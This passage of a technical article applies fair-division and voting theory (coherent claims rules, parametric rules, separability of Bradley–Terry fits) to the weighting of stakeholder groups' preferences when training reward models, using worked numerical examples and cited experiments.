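| Proportional | 7.69, 38.46, 53.85 | 92.31 | 38.46, 53.85 |
| Constrained equal awards | 10, 45, 45 | 90 | 45, 45 |
| Talmud | 5, 37.5, 57.5 | 95 | 37.5, 57.5 |
| Square roots, capped | 10, 41.22, 48.78 | 90 | 41.22, 48.78 |

All four rules pass, for these two claimants and in general, even though the largest claimant's award varies by more than 12 units across the rules. Capped division by a function of each claim belongs to a class that Harless described in 2016. According to *A Certain Notion of Strategy Freedom under Retail Competition in Claims Problems* (2024), the class includes proportional division and constrained equal awards. These correspond to powers of 1 and 0, respectively.

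For two claimants, the Talmud rule gives each the part that the other can't claim and splits the rest equally. If claimants owed 50 and 70 share 95, the first can claim at most 50, which leaves 45 for the second, and the second can claim at most 70, which leaves 25 for the first. They split the remaining 25 equally and end up with 37.5 and 57.5. Robert Aumann and Michael Maschler showed in 1985 that the Talmud rule is the only coherent way to extend this procedure to more claimants, just as Webster's method is the only coherent extension of ordinary rounding.

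In *Allocation under Unknown Overlaps*, Abraham and Avraham-Re'em (2026) extend the same two-person procedure in a different way, giving up coherence to do so. They consider a garment of which one person claims the whole and two others claim half each, without saying which half. Their rule gives the three people 14, 5 and 5 twenty-fourths. The first two together get 19 twenty-fourths, which the two-person procedure would split 13 to 6 rather than 14 to 5. Abraham and Avraham-Re'em argue that such cases differ from bankruptcy because all of a firm's debts can be valid at once, whereas claims to own the same object conflict, and a fair division may depend on how they overlap. Coherence is therefore less compelling when a claimant who leaves was disputing the same part that someone else claims.

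Homogeneity also means something different for claims. Claims and the pool are measured in the same unit, so doubling only the claims makes the shortage worse. Economists therefore call a rule homogeneous if multiplying the claims and the pool by the same number multiplies every award by that number. Thomson stresses that this requires more than giving the same division in dollars as in euros, because the rule must also divide a small pool in the same proportions as a large one when the claims are scaled to match.

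### Young's theorem

In 1987, Peyton Young identified all the coherent rules for claims that also satisfy symmetry and continuity. Symmetry requires that equal claims receive equal awards. Continuity requires that small changes in the claims or the pool never cause a jump in the awards. As Stovall (2013) states the result in *Asymmetric Parametric Division Rules*, a rule satisfies symmetry, continuity and coherence for pairs of claimants if and only if it is parametric, with a continuous schedule of awards.

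The schedule of a parametric rule is a function $f(c, \lambda)$ that gives the award for a claim of size $c$ at each value of a common parameter $\lambda$. One can think of $\lambda$ as a dial. At its lowest setting every claimant gets nothing, at its highest every claimant gets their full claim, and no award falls as the dial turns up. To divide a pool, the rule turns the dial until the awards add up to $E$. Stovall gives these schedules for three of the rules:

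$$\begin{aligned}
\text{proportional:} \quad & f(c, \lambda) = \lambda c, && 0 \leq \lambda \leq 1 \\
\text{constrained equal awards:} \quad & f(c, \lambda) = \min(c, \lambda), && 0 \leq \lambda \leq \infty \\
\text{constrained equal losses:} \quad & f(c, \lambda) = \max(0, c + \lambda), && -\infty \leq \lambda \leq 0
\end{aligned}$$

When three groups claim 10, 50 and 70 from a total of 100, the dial stops at about 0.77 for the proportional rule, at 45 for constrained equal awards, and at −10 for constrained equal losses. The last rule gives awards of 0, 40 and 60.

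The dial has the same role as the common divisor in a seat rule, and parametric rules are coherent for the same reason. When a claimant leaves with their award, the old setting still gives the others awards that add up to what is left. Another setting might give the same total, but then every award is the same too, because no award can fall as the dial turns up.

It is harder to prove that every symmetric, continuous and coherent rule has such a dial. Stovall explains that an important step is to show that these rules never reduce anyone's award when the pool grows. As two claimants share a growing pool, we can then see whether the one with claim $c$ reaches an award of $x$ before the one with claim $c'$ reaches $x'$. Stovall uses comparisons like this to order pairs of claim and award, and the parameter gives a position in that order.

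The schedule may depend on more than the size of a claim. In 2006 Marek Kaminski extended the theorem to claimants with several relevant characteristics. Symmetry then means that claimants who are alike in all of them are treated equally. *Path-Independent Deleveraging Rules* (2026) applies this version to trading accounts that differ in position size and equity. A stakeholder group's weight could likewise depend on its size and on how strongly a decision affects it, as long as one fixed schedule covers every combination.

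The parametric family is large, but the average of two of its rules can fall outside it. Averaging constrained equal awards with constrained equal losses gives 5, 42.5 and 52.5 in the example. The claimants owed 10 and 50 receive 47.5 together, but if they apply the averaged rule to that amount on their own, they get 6.88 and 40.63 instead of 5 and 42.5. Each of the two rules has its own parameter, and no single parameter reproduces the average. Thomson (2006) reports in *A Characterization of a Family of Rules* that no weighted average of these two rules for pairs of claimants extends coherently to larger groups, unless one rule always gets all the weight.

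### Conditions that narrow the family

In *Bi-Compositional Division Rules*, Schlegel (2026) asks which coherent rules also give consistent answers when the size of the pool changes. If the pool turns out to be smaller than announced, the claimants could start again or treat the announced awards as their new claims. If it is larger, they could start again or keep their awards and divide the extra money according to their unmet claims. In each case, Schlegel requires both methods to give the same result.

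The Talmud rule fails when the pool shrinks, because the result depends on whether the rule is applied to the original claims or to the earlier awards. If the pool in the example falls from 100 to 50, applying the rule to the original claims gives 5, 22.5 and 22.5. Treating the earlier awards of 5, 37.5 and 57.5 as claims gives 2.5, 18.75 and 28.75. The largest claimant would insist on the second calculation, and the other two would object.

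With these two requirements added, the rules that are coherent and treat equal claims equally form a family with a single parameter $\theta$. For every finite $\theta$ other than 0, the award $x_i$ for a claim $c_i$ satisfies

$$e^{\theta x_i} - 1 = \lambda\left(e^{\theta c_i} - 1\right),$$

where the rule chooses $\lambda$ so that the awards add up to the pool. As $\theta$ moves from minus infinity to plus infinity, the family runs from constrained equal awards, through proportional division at $\theta = 0$, to constrained equal losses. A lower $\theta$ always gives a more equal division. Christopher Chambers had conjectured that only those three rules met the requirements, and Schlegel's family shows that there is a continuum between them.

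Homogeneity eliminates the rest of the continuum and leaves only the three. The rule at $\theta = 0.02$, for example, is not homogeneous. Claims of 10, 50 and 70 on 100 receive 6.83, 37.93 and 55.24, while claims of 1, 5 and 7 on 10 receive 0.76, 3.84 and 5.40, which is closer to proportional division. A non-homogeneous rule can treat large estates differently from small ones, as most tax schedules do with incomes.

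According to Schlegel, Hervé Moulin showed in 2000 that when the pool comes in whole units, only priority rules meet both coherence and the two requirements on changes in the pool. A priority rule puts the claimants in a fixed order and satisfies each one in full before moving to the next, so it can't treat equal claims equally. The range of acceptable compromises between equality and proportionality exists only because the pool is divisible.

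### Minimums that depend on who is present

Giménez-Gómez and Peris proposed a rule in 2014 that first gives everyone the amount of the smallest claim, then divides the rest in proportion to unmet claims. With claims of 10, 50 and 70 on 100, each claimant first gets 10, and the remaining 70 is divided between the larger two in the ratio 40 to 60, so the awards are 10, 38 and 52. If the claimant owed 10 leaves with that award, the smallest claim becomes 50. The remaining 90 is too little to give both claimants 50, so the rule gives them 45 each, which moves 7 units from the largest claimant to the middle one. In their 2026 paper, Bandyopadhyay and colleagues attribute this failure of coherence to the rule's use of the smallest claim present.

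They replace the smallest claim with a fixed minimum that doesn't depend on who the claimants are. If each claimant first gets 20, or their full claim if that is lower, the awards are 10, 38.75 and 51.25. The two larger claimants get the same amounts when they divide 90 on their own. Thomson reports a theorem about rules under which two claimants divide equally up to some point and then in proportion to their unmet claims. Such a rule extends coherently to larger groups only if that point is the same fixed amount for every pair, or the smaller claim where that is lower.

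A fixed minimum causes its own problem when money arrives in instalments. Bandyopadhyay and colleagues list consistency under a growing pool among the properties of their rules, but their own example contradicts this if the minimum stays the same. With claims of 50 and 100, a pool of 100 and a minimum of 25, the awards are 37.5 and 62.5. If the first 50 arrives earlier, each claimant gets 25. Applying the rule to the other 50 gives each a second 25, for a total of 50 each. Whoever applies the rule therefore has to keep a record of who has already received the minimum.

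Limits based on the size of the pool can also make a rule incoherent. One variant of proportional division first cuts any claim larger than the pool to the size of the pool. For claims of 10, 50 and 70 on a pool of 60, it gives 5, 25 and 30. If the first claimant leaves with 5, the pool shrinks to 55, so the rule cuts the largest claim to 55 instead of 60, and the other two claimants get 26.19 and 28.81. Thomson notes that even the two-claimant version of this rule cannot be extended coherently to more claimants.

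### A protected share for small groups

A protected minimum for small groups has the same problem if it is a percentage. Suppose groups A, B and C have weights of 94, 3 and 3 and share a pool of 100 in proportion to weight, except that every group gets at least 10% of the pool. B and C each get 10, and A gets the remaining 80. If C leaves with its 10, A and B share 90. The minimum is now 9, so B gets 9 and A gets 81.

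In reverse, this is a version of the new states paradox. Suppose A and B start with 81 and 9 units, and C then joins, bringing the 10 units it will receive. A then loses one unit to B. In *Solidarity to achieve stability*, Alcalde-Unzu, Gallo and colleagues (2023) study a condition that forbids this by requiring that newcomers never benefit one existing member while harming another, whether or not the pool changes. They prove that a rule meets this condition exactly when it is coherent and never reduces anyone's share as the pool grows. With such a rule, a developer can add stakeholder groups over time without any existing group gaining at another's expense.

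Two other rules also give 80, 10 and 10 but pass the test. One fixes the minimum at 10 units, whatever the size of the pool. The other has no minimum and adds 10 to every weight, which makes the weights 104, 13 and 13. The table shows how the three rules respond to changes.

| Rule | A, B and C share 100 | A and B share 90 | A, B and C share 200 | All weights ten times as large, pool of 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
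| Minimum of 10% of the pool | 80, 10, 10 | 81, 9 | 160, 20, 20 | 80, 10, 10 |
| Minimum of 10 units | 80, 10, 10 | 80, 10 | 180, 10, 10 | 80, 10, 10 |
| Add 10 to every weight | 80, 10, 10 | 80, 10 | 160, 20, 20 | 92.2, 3.9, 3.9 |

Each rule has a different weakness. The percentage minimum is incoherent. The fixed minimum protects small groups less and less as the pool grows, and a pool below 30 can't cover all three minimums. The effect of the added constant depends on the unit of the weights, so replacing headcounts with percentages would change the result.

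Dividing in proportion to a fixed power of the weights avoids all three weaknesses. A power of about 0.604 also gives 80, 10 and 10, and the shares don't change when the pool grows or the weights are measured in a different unit. But this method doesn't guarantee any group a minimum. If the weights were 99, 0.5 and 0.5, the same power would give the two small groups only 3.8 each.

This conflict is unavoidable. Suppose a continuous rule uses only the weights and the pool, is coherent and homogeneous, increases every share in proportion to the pool, and guarantees each of three groups some positive percentage whatever the weights. By coherence, the split between two groups depends only on their weights and their combined total. Because shares are proportional to the pool, the ratio between the two shares depends only on the weights. With three groups, the ratio of A's share to C's must equal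 the ratio of A's to B's times the ratio of B's to C's, so the shares must be proportional to some function $g$ of the weights. Homogeneity makes $g$ a power. If the power is positive, a group's share can approach zero as its weight shrinks, and if it is negative, the share can approach zero as the weight grows. Both violate the guarantee, so the power must be 0, which means the rule ignores the weights and splits the pool equally.

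A developer who wants to use unequal weights and still promise every group a percentage must therefore give up one of these conditions. The fixed minimum is the easiest compromise if the size of the pool is known and stable. An added constant works better if the pool varies but the weights have a natural unit, such as the number of people in each group. Either way, the developer has to set the number in advance and keep it when groups join or leave. Recalculating it from the average weight, the smallest group or the number of groups present would make the split incoherent again.

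## What is being divided when preferences are combined

The rules for seats and money all divide a pool. A group that leaves takes its share, and the others have a smaller pool to divide. When a developer combines preferences, the pool is less obvious. It could be the labelling budget or loss weights, influence on the learned scores, the model's answers, or satisfaction with the result, and the coherence test means something different in each case.

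Suppose groups A, B and C have weights of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 and need a single score for an answer. A would give it 0, B would give it 10 and C would give it 20. If the rule takes the weighted mean, the score is

$$0.5 \cdot 0 + 0.3 \cdot 10 + 0.2 \cdot 20 = 7.$$

When C leaves, the weights of A and B become 0.625 and 0.375, and the score falls to 3.75. The ratio of the two weights is still 5 to 3, but the score has moved almost halfway towards A's preferred value.

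| A share of | What C takes with it | What A and B then decide | The coherence test is |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labels or loss weight | 20% of the comparisons or the weight | How to divide the other 80% | Trivial for fixed weights, informative for others |
| Pull on the score | Its influence, which is not part of any total | A new score, with no total to hold fixed | Undefined, or trivial if C's pull stays behind |
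| The model's answers | 20% of the answers | How to divide the other 80% | Informative |
| Satisfaction | A level of utility | The best result for A and B that keeps C at that level | Undefined until someone measures utility |

### Labels and loss weights

A labelling budget is an ordinary pool of money, and fixed weights divide it coherently. If the developer buys 10,000 comparisons and C leaves with its 2,000, A and B still get 5,000 and 3,000 of the remaining 8,000. Comparisons come in whole numbers, so a developer who rounds by largest remainders could in principle run into the same paradoxes that arise when parliamentary seats are allocated, but a difference of one comparison hardly matters among thousands.

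The test is more useful when the weights depend on how training goes, as in the method of Ramesh and colleagues. Taken to its limit, a rule that shifts weight towards the worst-fitted groups minimises the largest error. In the example it settles on a score of 10, which is 10 points from both A and C and exactly what B wants. A and C have the largest error, so each has half of the weight and B has none. After C leaves, the score moves to 5, and A and B have half of the weight each. A's share of the weight held by A and B has fallen from all of it to half, which is a failure of coherence, although a developer might accept it to protect the worst-off group.

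A share of the labels is also a weak claim if the labellers are only standing in for someone else. *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (2026) describes an "extension" model, in which annotators extend the designers' own judgement, and gives OpenAI's InstructGPT as an example. The InstructGPT researchers wrote that they were aligning the model to their own preferences, and they used 75% agreement with their own judgements as a soft cut-off when choosing labellers. Under the extension model, labellers have no claim of their own, and splitting the labelling work coherently doesn't make the result fair to anyone.

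### Pull on the scores

A group's pull on the score can be defined as its weight times the distance from the current score to the score it prefers. At a score of 7, the pulls are

$$0.5(0 - 7) = -3.5, \quad 0.3(10 - 7) = 0.9, \quad 0.2(20 - 7) = 2.6.$$

The pulls add up to zero, which makes 7 the weighted mean. When C leaves, its pull of 2.6 disappears, and the score falls to 3.75, where the pulls of A and B cancel out. As with the fitted gap between X and Y in the earlier example, this change is not a failure of coherence, because A and B have no total to divide again.

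One could create a reduced problem by keeping C's pull of 2.6 as a constant after C has left. A and B would then settle on 7 again, since

$$0.5(0 - 7) + 0.3(10 - 7) + 2.6 = 0.$$

But this version of the test is too easy. Any rule that minimises a weighted sum of smooth, convex losses passes it, because the original score is the point where C's pull balances the combined pull of the others.

Some training methods do give each group a separate, removable part. Tamine, Sakhi and colleagues (2025), in *Shapley-based Data Valuation for LLM Alignment via Sequential Preference Optimization*, train a language model on one source of comparisons after another, each time measuring changes from the model that the previous stage produced. They prove that with perfect optimisation, each source $i$ adds its own fixed term $f_i$, whatever the order. For a set $S$ of sources, the trained model gives answer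 $y$ to prompt $x$ with a probability proportional to

$$\pi_0(y \mid x)\, \exp\Big(\sum_{i \in S} f_i(x, y)\Big),$$

where $\pi_0$ is the original model. Removing a source deletes its term and leaves the other terms unchanged.

The disadvantage is that the terms add up instead of averaging out, so the result is no longer a compromise between the groups, although each group still has a well-defined part of it. Suppose two equally large groups each prefer X to Y 75% of the time, and the original model gives both answers equally often. A single Bradley–Terry model fitted to all their comparisons predicts a 75% preference for X. Training on one group after the other with the same loss, at a scale of 1, triples the odds of X each time, so the model gives X 90% of the time. A third group with the same preferences would raise this to 96%.

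### Answers and satisfaction

A developer could also keep the three positions separate and have the model give answers that suit A 50% of the time, B 30% and C 20%. The average position is again 7. If C leaves and its 20% of the answers are removed, the average falls to 3.75, but the remaining answers don't change. Of the four kinds of share, this one is the most like seats. *Beyond RLHF and NLHF* (2025) describes such a condition, group preference matching, which requires a model to reproduce the groups' preferences in proportion to their population weights.

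A group's share of the training data can differ from its share of the model's answers. Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *How Does Post-Training Shape LLM Value Preferences?*, trained three language models with seven to eight billion parameters on survey answers from pairs of American groups, such as Democrats and Republicans. They varied one group's share of the training examples from 0% to 100% in steps of ten points. On questions covered in training, the better-represented group's share of the model's answers exceeded its share of the examples by 5.5 to 14.2 percentage points on average, depending on the model and the pair of groups. On other questions, the models' answers usually leaned towards that group less than the training data did.

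This amplification is compatible with coherence. A rule that divided answers in proportion to the squares of the weights would also favour large groups, and it would pass the test. The test needs at least three groups to reveal a failure, because when one of two groups leaves, the other keeps what it had.

If a share means satisfaction, C leaves with a level of utility. Suppose each group loses one unit of utility for every point between the score and its preferred value. C is 13 units short of its ideal, so when A and B choose again, they must pick a score of either 7 or 33 to keep C at that level. Specifying the utilities therefore makes the reduced problem well defined, and its result depends on the rule that combines them.

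### Why a shared model is unlike a parliament

A reward model's scores are what economists call non-rival, meaning that one group's use of them takes nothing from another. Seats in a parliament are different, because only one party can hold each seat. Three people who share an office may disagree about the temperature, but they all experience the same one. If one of them goes home, the others can choose a new temperature, but the person who left had no share of the old one for them to divide. In the same way, A, B and C disagree about what the score should be, but they all use the whole score of 7 and none of them has a share of it.

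This is also true of many elections. A city has one mayor, who also governs the people who voted for someone else. Dai and Fleisig compare voting with reward learning under four headings, none of which covers giving each voter a share.

| | Voting | Reward learning |
|---|---|---|
| Options | Fixed and finite | Samples from an infinite space of prompts and answers |
| Input | A fixed set of voters, who often rank every option | Evaluators, not always representative, who each compare a few options |
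| Goal | One winner or a set of winners | A function that scores any option |
| Evaluation | Axioms, or the utility lost by the choice | Accuracy on new options, or the quality of the resulting model |

Tests from single-winner elections, such as separability, therefore carry over to reward models more easily than tests from apportionment.

Dai and Fleisig also treat evaluators as a sample from a larger population. On that view, removing a group should mean that the model no longer serves that part of the population. Losing the labels of a few of the group's members only changes the sample, and a good method should tolerate that.

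Nobody seems to have replied directly to their comparison, but later papers have developed the axioms. *Axiom Satisfiability of Linear Rewards in Alignment* (2026) discusses results showing that even an optimally trained linear reward model can score one answer above another that everyone prefers. In *Differential Voting*, An, Nakshbandi and Du (2026) argue that the loss function is the voting rule, and they design losses that approximate different rules. If they are right, a developer who changes the loss between two fits has also changed the voting rule, so the fits no longer test the same thing.

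### When people belong to several groups

In the examples so far, a group could leave without taking part of another group with it. Real labellers have an age, a region and a political view all at once. Suppose a developer gives equal weight to each of these 100 people:

| | Urban | Rural |
|---|---|---|
| Young | 30 | 10 |
| Older | 20 | 40 |

Urban and rural people each start with half of the weight. If the young leave, 20 urban and 40 rural people remain, so the ratio of urban to rural weight falls from 1:1 to 1:2. The urban group's entitlement has shrunk because it lost more of its members than the rural group did, so the change doesn't show that the rule has failed. The coherence test applies only when the remaining claimants have the same entitlements as before.

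The solution is to apply the test to claimants who don't overlap, either the four cells of the table or the individual people. The older urban and older rural people had weights in the ratio 1 to 2 before the young left, and they still do. The developer can then add these weights to report a share for any larger group, but the shares of overlapping groups will not add up to 100%.

Quotas for each attribute can make a rule incoherent even between cells. Suppose the young must have half of the total weight and so must urban people. A common way to meet both quotas is to rescale the rows and columns of the table in turn until the totals are right. This gives the young urban and older rural cells 35.5% of the weight each, and the other two cells 14.5% each. If the young urban people then leave with their 35.5%, the rule can meet both quotas for the rest only by splitting it equally between the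 young rural and older urban cells, so the 40 older rural people, who had 35.5% of the original weight, get nothing.

Sana and colleagues also derive their lottery weights from quotas, so a person's weight can depend on who else is in the pool. A developer can avoid this problem by calculating the weights once for the full pool and keeping them when someone leaves. But this requires detailed records of who made each comparison. Sana and colleagues note that public preference datasets rarely include such records, though PRISM, the dataset they used, does.

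### How to test a trained model

A developer can test a trained model for coherence in six steps:

1. Decide what counts as a share, and fix the rest of the rule: the loss, the starting model, the training settings and the formula for the group weights.
2. Train on the data from all the groups, and record each group's share.
3. Remove one group's data, and note the total share that the remaining groups held. Leave their data and entitlements unchanged.
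4. Train again on the remaining groups, from the same starting model and by the same rule.
5. Compare how the remaining groups divide their total before and after. The scores themselves may change.
6. Repeat both fits with different random seeds, and repeat the comparison for each of the other groups.

A reward model doesn't write answers, so its output shares must be measured indirectly. One option is to have it score a fixed set of candidate answers to each prompt, then count how often the highest-scoring answer is the one each group prefers. This works only for prompts on which the groups disagree. Liu and colleagues faced the same issue with their language models, so they kept only the survey questions on which the two groups' majority answers fell on opposite sides of the scale.

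Outsiders can't carry out the first step unless the developer publishes the rule. Mishra (2023), in *AI Alignment and Social Choice*, proposed that developers include their voting rule in the model card, the document that describes a model's training and limits. For a coherence test, developers would also have to state in the card how the group weights change when a group joins or leaves.

The second fit has to start from the original model, because further training may not erase a departed group's influence. Liu and colleagues took models that already favoured one party and trained them further on a balanced set of examples. Ordinary supervised training restored equal treatment. But direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a language model on comparisons without a separate reward model, left the models close to their earlier preference. The specialised models in *PAFO* begin as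 copies of a model trained on everyone's data, so they would be unsuitable as refits.

Differences between seeds can look like incoherence. *Towards Reliable, Uncertainty-Aware Alignment* (2025) compared ten reward models that shared a frozen language model and differed only in the layer that produces the score. Even the difference in score between two answers varied across the models, so their scores differed by more than a constant. In experiments by Liu and colleagues, one group's share of the answers had a standard deviation of 1.2 to 7.6 percentage points across three seeds, depending on the model and the training method.

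A developer can use these figures to estimate roughly how many runs a test needs. Suppose the shares of A and B should be 62.5% and 37.5% of their combined total, but the refitted model gives 70% and 30%. With three seeds per fit, the standard error of the difference is about 1 point at the low end of that range, so the 7.5-point shift would be clear evidence of incoherence. At the high end, the standard error is about 6 points, so the shift could easily be noise, and the developer would need about 19 seeds per fit to reduce the standard error to 2.5 points.

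Removing a group also leaves less data, which can change a model regardless of whose data was removed. A useful control is to remove the same number of comparisons at random. Oh, Deepak and colleagues (2026), in *Steerable Cultural Preference Optimization of Reward Models*, used a similar control for a method that trains on a selected 58% of a country's comparisons. Training on the selected data gave an average accuracy of 63.7%, compared with 60.3% for random subsets of the same size, so the choice of comparisons made a difference.

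### Experiments with subgroups

No published work appears to apply the apportionment test to reward models, although several experiments from 2025 and 2026 cover parts of it. Oh and colleagues come closest to refitting a reward model for each group. They took two existing reward models and trained each further on PRISM comparisons from one country at a time, for seven countries, with three seeds per setting. The table shows how often the models then correctly predicted the choices of other people from the same country.

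| Reward model | Before country training | After country training |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAssistant, average of seven countries | 58.6% | 62.1% |
| OpenAssistant, Mexico | 51.6% | 60.9% |
| OpenAssistant, South Africa | 64.1% | 61.8% |
| Tülu 3, average of seven countries | 62.6% | 62.9% |

The gain depends on the starting model much more than we would expect if a country's data had a fixed effect of its own. But Oh and colleagues never pool several countries and then remove one, so we can't tell from their results whether the remaining countries would keep their relative shares.

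Ali, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment*, also trained separate models for different groups, using DPO to train language models. They collected ratings from 1,095 people in the United States and Germany and used the same amount of data from both groups in each pair. Across seven base models, training on liberals' ratings gave emotional awareness scores 0.049 higher than training on conservatives' ratings, and training on White participants' ratings gave scores 0.046 higher than training on Black participants' ratings. Training on women's ratings gave toxicity scores 0.035 lower than training on men's. Group size can't explain these differences because the amounts of data were equal, so whose ratings the developer uses does affect the model. But the effects can't simply be added, because the three comparisons overlap. A White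 liberal woman, for example, belongs to a group in each of them.

Two other experiments remove data and train again. Verhoeven, Mishra and Shutova (2026), in *What do Reward Models Memorize?*, trained the same reward model on 25 random subsets of a dataset, split by user, so that each comparison appeared in 20 of them. They measured how much worse the model predicted a choice when it had not seen that comparison. In one of their two datasets, it did much worse on unseen choices by people with at most a secondary education. These people didn't differ from the others in English proficiency or in the topics they discussed, but almost all of them came from a second wave of recruitment. Researchers who removed this group in a coherence test might therefore mistake an effect of the recruitment method for a difference in values.

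Tamine and colleagues tested whether their additive theory holds in real training, using combinations of three, six and nine sources of comparisons. They first trained the same combination several times with different seeds and measured the average difference between the results, which they called the retraining floor. Then they changed the order of the sources, or predicted the combined model from models trained on one source each. In every case, the discrepancy was at most twice the floor. Their sources are collections of prompts, not social groups, and they trained language models one source at a time, so the result doesn't extend to reward models fitted to pooled comparisons. But the retraining floor is a suitable yardstick for a coherence test, because it shows how much two fits differ when no group has been removed.

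The seven countries in Oh and colleagues' study would be enough for a first full test. It would take eight fits from the same starting model: one on all seven countries, and seven that each leave out a different country. Each fit would be repeated over enough seeds to measure the noise floor.

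## Pooled pairwise comparisons and the rankings learned from them

Separability, the part-to-whole test, applies when a developer merges two groups' comparisons. If $r_1$ and $r_2$ are the scores fitted to two datasets and $r$ is the score fitted to the pool, separability requires, for any two options $x$ and $y$,

$$r_1(x) > r_1(y) \ \text{ and } \ r_2(x) > r_2(y) \quad \Longrightarrow \quad r(x) > r(y).$$

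Unlike coherence, separability starts from the parts and allows no inference back to them. A pooled model may therefore put X above Y even though most of group C preferred Y. (Budget division has a part-to-whole test of its own, population consistency, which compares amounts instead of rankings.)

With only two options, if the Bradley–Terry model scores X above Y in each of two groups, it also does so when their choices are pooled. The model scores X above Y exactly when more of the choices favour X, and two majorities for X always add up to a majority for X. With three or more options, pooling can reverse the order.

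### Rules that add up points

Voting theorists studied separability long before reward models existed, for elections in which each voter ranks all the candidates. The main results come from J. H. Smith in 1973 and Peyton Young, who also worked on the apportionment theorems, in 1975. Among rules that treat all voters alike and all candidates alike, essentially only the positional scoring rules are separable. These rules give a candidate a fixed number of points for each position on a ballot and rank the candidates by their total points. Plurality voting gives one point for first place and none for any other place. With three candidates, the Borda count gives 2, 1 and 0 points for first, second and third place.

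These rules pass because a candidate's total in the whole electorate is the sum of its totals in the parts, so a candidate that is ahead in both parts is ahead overall. More surprisingly, hardly any other rules pass.

The drawback of scoring rules is that they sometimes override majorities. Suppose three voters rank the candidates a, b, c and two rank them b, c, a. Majorities prefer a to b, a to c and b to c, so the majority order is a, b, c. But the Borda count puts b first, with 7 points to a's 6. Noothigattu, Peters and Procaccia (2020) point out in *Axioms for Learning from Pairwise Comparisons* that no positional scoring rule always follows the majority order when there is one.

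### Two datasets that agree and a pool that doesn't

In an early example of pooled comparisons given by Noothigattu and colleagues, researchers asked online workers which of two patients should receive a kidney, fitted one Bradley–Terry model to all the answers, and used the resulting ranking to help an exchange algorithm set priorities. The pooled datasets could also come from voters in two cities or from two halves of a sports season, as in *An impossibility theorem for paired comparisons* (2016).

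Noothigattu and colleagues use three options to show that this kind of fitting isn't separable. Each entry in the table gives the first-named option's wins, then its losses.

| Comparison | Dataset 1 | Dataset 2 | Pool |
|---|---|---|---|
| a against c | 6–4 | 6–4 | 12–8 |
| c against b | 100–1 | none | 100–1 |
| b against a | none | 100–1 | 100–1 |

They fit the Thurstone–Mosteller model, which differs from Bradley–Terry only in using the bell curve instead of the logistic curve to turn a difference in scores into a probability. The next table gives their scores and the corresponding Bradley–Terry scores, with a fixed at 0.

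| Model | Dataset 1 | Dataset 2 | Pool |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thurstone–Mosteller | b = −2.58, c = −0.25 | b = 2.33, c = −0.25 | b = 0.99, c = 1.97 |
| Bradley–Terry | b = −5.01, c = −0.41 | b = 4.61, c = −0.41 | b = 1.95, c = 3.90 |

Both datasets put a above c. The pool puts c above b and b above a, under either model.

The Bradley–Terry figures are easy to check, because the best fit makes each option's predicted number of wins equal to its actual number. In Dataset 1, c has to beat b with a chance of 100/101, so the gap between them is $\log 100 = 4.61$, and a has to beat c 60% of the time, which takes a gap of $\log 1.5 = 0.41$. In the pool, c won 108 times. The data look the same if we swap the gap between a and b with the gap between b and c, so b must lie halfway between a and c. If $x$ is half the distance from a to c and $\sigma(t) = 1/(1 + e^{-t})$, then

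$$101\,\sigma(x) + 20\,\sigma(2x) = 108,$$

and the solution is $x \approx 1.95$.

In Dataset 1, only the ten direct comparisons between a and c provide evidence about their relative ranking. The dataset compares b only with c, so b's score can be set wherever it fits best without affecting the other two. The same is true of Dataset 2, which compares b only with a. Once the datasets are merged, b links a to c. In the pooled data, c nearly always beats b and b nearly always beats a, which is much stronger evidence for c over a than a 12–8 record is for a over c.

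The three majorities in the pool also form a cycle (a beats c, c beats b and b beats a), although neither dataset contains one. No ranking can respect all three, and the fitted ranking goes against the weakest, a over c. The model predicts only a 2% chance that a beats c, although a won 60% of their contests, and its total loss is 78.0. If a must score at least as high as c, the best fit gives a, b and c equal scores, with a loss of 153.9. Noothigattu and colleagues call the model's behaviour "perfectly sensible" for this reason. At the same 60–40 split, people would have to compare a and c more than 495 times, instead of 20, before the pooled fit put a on top.

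Noothigattu and colleagues prove that this failure can occur with any smooth, strictly increasing curve whose logarithm is strictly concave, which covers both models. They start with a and c exactly tied in each dataset. When the datasets are pooled, the symmetry of the data puts c strictly above b and b strictly above a. The fitted scores change continuously with the data, so c stays ahead in the pool when a is given a small enough lead over c in each dataset.

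### When people compare every pair equally often

Noothigattu and colleagues estimated how common such failures are by sampling pairs of three-option datasets uniformly from those that compare every pair of options equally often. The Thurstone–Mosteller model violated separability for about 1.5% of the dataset pairs. The rate rises with the number of options because there are more pairs whose order can flip. For comparison, among three-option datasets with a consistent majority order, the same model overrode that order in 17.8% and Bradley–Terry did so in 16.6%.

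The 1.5% rate doesn't carry over to Bradley–Terry, whose rate is exactly zero with equal numbers of comparisons and unrestricted scores, because it then ranks the options by Borda count. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023) prove this equivalence in *Distributional Preference Learning* for preference learning from people who disagree, assuming unlimited data on pairs drawn uniformly at random. They define an option's Borda count as its average chance of being preferred to the other options.

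The proof uses the matching of actual and predicted wins again. Suppose the dataset contains $n$ comparisons of every pair, and $W_i$ is the number that option $i$ won. At the best fit,

$$W_i = n \sum_{j \neq i} \sigma(r_i - r_j).$$

If $r_i$ is greater than $r_k$, then $i$ has a better predicted chance than $k$ against every third option, and a better than even chance against $k$ itself. So the right-hand side is larger for $i$ than for $k$, and $i$ must have won more often. Scores and win totals therefore give the same order. Win totals add up when datasets are merged, just as points do, so the method is separable, even if the datasets differ in size. It remains separable when groups are weighted, because multiplying all of a group's comparisons by one number leaves every pair with the same total weight.

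The Thurstone–Mosteller model can rank a above c in each of two datasets but c above a when they are pooled, because it gives more weight to upsets in lopsided contests. Suppose each dataset has 1,000 comparisons of every pair. In the first, every pair is tied except that a beats c 501–499. In the second, a beats b 998–2, c beats b 957–43, and c beats a 530–470. Thurstone–Mosteller ranks a above c in both. In the second dataset, b is so weak that c's 43 losses to it outweigh c's lead over a in their direct contests. In the pooled data, b is rated much stronger, so those losses count less and c ranks above a. Bradley–Terry ranks by total wins here. In the second dataset c has 1,487 wins and a has 1,468, so Bradley–Terry ranks c above a there and a above c in the first.

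### Uneven comparisons

In the 2020 counterexample, each dataset omits one of the three pairs and compares one of the remaining pairs ten times as often as the other. Ranking by win rate would have avoided the reversal. In Dataset 1, c won 104 of its 111 comparisons (94%) and a won 60%. In Dataset 2, c won 40% and a won 6%. So c ranks above a in both datasets, as it does in the pooled data.

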